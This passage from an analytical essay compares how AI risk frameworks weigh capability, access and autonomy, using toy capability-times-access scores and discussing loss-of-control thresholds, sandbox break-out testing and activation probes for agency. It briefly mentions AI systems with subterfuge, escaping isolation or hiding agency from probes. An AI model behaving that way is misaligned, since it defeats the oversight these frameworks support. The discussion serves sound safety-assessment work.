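The Critical threshold also requires some autonomy. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, a model reaches it by finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities and by planning and carrying out novel attacks, with little or no human involvement. An assessor who combined this rating with a separate autonomy score could count the ability to work alone twice. The autonomy score would still add information if it recorded only whether a person has to approve the agent's actions.

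OpenAI takes access into account when it chooses safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, explains that any model rated High in biology and chemistry needs security controls, but it needs safeguards against misuse only if outsiders can use it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described checking at each stage whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". For example, OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems it uses for training. The framework may soon treat access differently, since OpenAI was revising it in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

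Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "capability or usage" thresholds that measure different things. The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern how much a model could help people make them. The threshold for misaligned AI is met only if people rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic would consider the threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the speed of progress is an effect on the world, so this second condition is closer to impact than to capability.

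Applying simple thresholds to X and Y shows how much this choice matters:

| An agent needs attention if it has | X (5, 1) | Y (2, 4) | X with Y's access (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of 4 or more | Yes | No | Yes |
| Access of 3 or more | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both capability and access of 3 or more | No | No | Yes |

The last rule resembles Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI. Only capability and access together trigger it, which implies a strong interaction between them. It would be a poor guide to accidents like the one at Knight Capital, which required very little capability.

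### Acting on access first

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from November 2025, Stix and colleagues recommend acting first on an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. They think a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or how strong they would have to be. For example, researchers disagree about whether an AI must be able to copy itself for "autonomous replication and adaptation" to become a danger. Thresholds for single capabilities can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities that are each below the threshold.

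Changes in Anthropic's thresholds support Stix and colleagues' point. When they wrote, the company's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The 2026 policy instead uses the far more demanding standard of replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

Access is easier to check. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the agent's task requires it and considering every action it could make possible. The second step is close to assessing efficacy on the access reading.

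The scoring example shows why this can work even if nobody knows how capable the model is. Suppose its capability score could be anywhere from 1 to 5. If its access score is 4, multiplying the two scores gives a rating between 4 and 20. Cutting access to 1 gives a rating between 1 and 5, so the rating falls by three quarters whatever the model's capability.

Under the bottleneck rule, a smaller cut in Y's access, from 4 to 3, would leave its rating at 2, because its capability is already the bottleneck. The company would lose some of the agent's usefulness without reducing the risk. But the lower access limit would still protect the company if it later installed a better model, provided that the model couldn't get around the limit.

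Stix and colleagues illustrate how deployment context affects risk by contrasting a military AI that only transcribes archived documents with one that helps select targets. They classify critical infrastructure, military use and AI research as high-stakes settings. They expect competition to erode restrictions on access, so they present their approach as useful now but not as a permanent substitute for measuring capability.

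### Can agency be measured separately from intelligence?

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose regulating an agent's "agency" directly, as a property independent of intelligence. They argue that existing benchmarks, including Vending-Bench, mix the two. Their proposal has three measures:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
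- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by changing its strategy when the first attempt fails.

The definitions only partly exclude capability. A crude program that always picks the cheapest option has very rigid preferences and needs almost no intelligence. But making reasonable assumptions and finding new strategies both take skill. An agent that keeps repeating the same failed command is persistent in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't clearly meet Boddy and Joseph's definition.

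Their method of measurement might do better than their definitions. They want to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while running). An operator would set a target for each measure between −1 and 1, and software would adjust the model while it worked:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

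The direction is the pattern of activations associated with a property such as persistence. The software would adjust the direction's strength until a second probe gave the target reading. The probes don't measure whether the agent succeeds, so a weak model could in principle score high on persistence. Boddy and Joseph hope that agency would be harder for a deceptive model to hide from the probes than in its outputs.

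The probes could also pick up skill, depending on the examples used to train them. If most examples of persistence show an agent solving a problem at the second attempt, the probe may learn to recognise competent problem-solving. Researchers could check this by including examples of agents that persist and fail, and of agents that could succeed but give up. Boddy and Joseph haven't run such a test, and acknowledge that their approach still needs empirical validation.

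Even if the measures were perfectly separate, the effect of one on an agent's impact could depend on another. Suppose both models in the earlier 20-step money transfer repair half of their errors. Reducing their persistence enough to stop these repairs would lower the weak model's success rate by about 24 percentage points, but the strong model's by only about 9.

Boddy and Joseph's measures also leave out what an agent has access to. Two agents could have the same scores for rigidity, independence and persistence even if one can spend a company's money and the other can only draft emails. Boddy and Joseph account for this with different agency limits for different fields, and suggest that insurers could charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive settings. Their measures could help assess propensity and autonomy, but they can't replace a measure of efficacy in either sense.

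### A stronger model with the same permissions

Now suppose the company that uses Y to pay its bills replaces the old model with the one from X and leaves the permissions alone. This produces the same combination as giving X the access of Y, so the rating rises from 6 to 9, from 8 to 20 or from 2 to 4, depending on the rule. An assessor might not notice the change at all, however:

| What the assessor uses | What the assessor would notice | What the assessor could miss |
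|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The new model is above a threshold that the old one was below | Improvements that cross no threshold, and what this agent is allowed to do |
| Deployment context, affordances and permissions | The agent can still pay bills | How much better the new model is at using that access |
| The four-score profile | A higher level of goal complexity or generality | Improvements within a level, and greater expected impact if the efficacy score reflects only access |
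| Boddy and Joseph's agency measures | A change in rigidity, independence or persistence | Greater skill, and the permission to pay |

This upgrade could easily cross none of a developer's thresholds, because they cover only a few dangerous fields. A model could become much better at handling invoices, or at defrauding suppliers, without crossing a threshold for weapons or AI research. If both models were rated High in cybersecurity, that rating wouldn't change either.

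Someone who followed Stix and colleagues' advice should still review the deployment. They recommend a new assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes, which includes a change in capability. But a list of permissions wouldn't show that a review was due, because the upgrade doesn't change the permissions. The assessor would also need a record of which model the agent uses.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call agentic profiles "dynamic" and see a case for "regular deployment-specific reappraisal". They also ask when a modified agent becomes a different agent, but don't give a rule. Even a reappraisal right after a model upgrade might miss the change, because the levels are broad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is already at GC.4 for goal complexity and G.3 for generality. The next level of goal complexity requires an agent to generate its own goals without limit, and the next level of generality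 requires it to work across most human cognitive domains. A model could be far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at paying bills and still get the same four scores.

An assessor who used Boddy and Joseph's measures on a different model would probably have to train new probes, because models represent information differently. The same setting might also affect that model's behaviour differently. Boddy and Joseph define one unit of adjustment by how much a probe's reading varies across a set of test tasks, and they expect this to make settings comparable between models. They haven't yet shown that the same setting produces equally persistent behaviour in a weak model and a strong one.

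Without further tests, none of these approaches would show whether the upgrade makes accidents less likely. As a rough illustration, suppose the assessor rates intended impact as capability × access and accidental impact as (6 − capability) × access. The upgrade raises intended impact from 8 to 20 and lowers accidental impact from 16 to 4. The two ratings add up to 24 both before and after, so their sum would hide the change.

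Keeping only a combined rating also makes it harder to predict what an upgrade will do. Suppose another agent has a capability of 4 and an access score of 2. Multiplying these gives a rating of 8, the same as Y had before the upgrade. If both agents switch to a model with a capability of 5, Y's rating rises to 20 and the other agent's to only 10. An assessor could have calculated this difference before the upgrades, but only by recording capability and access separately.
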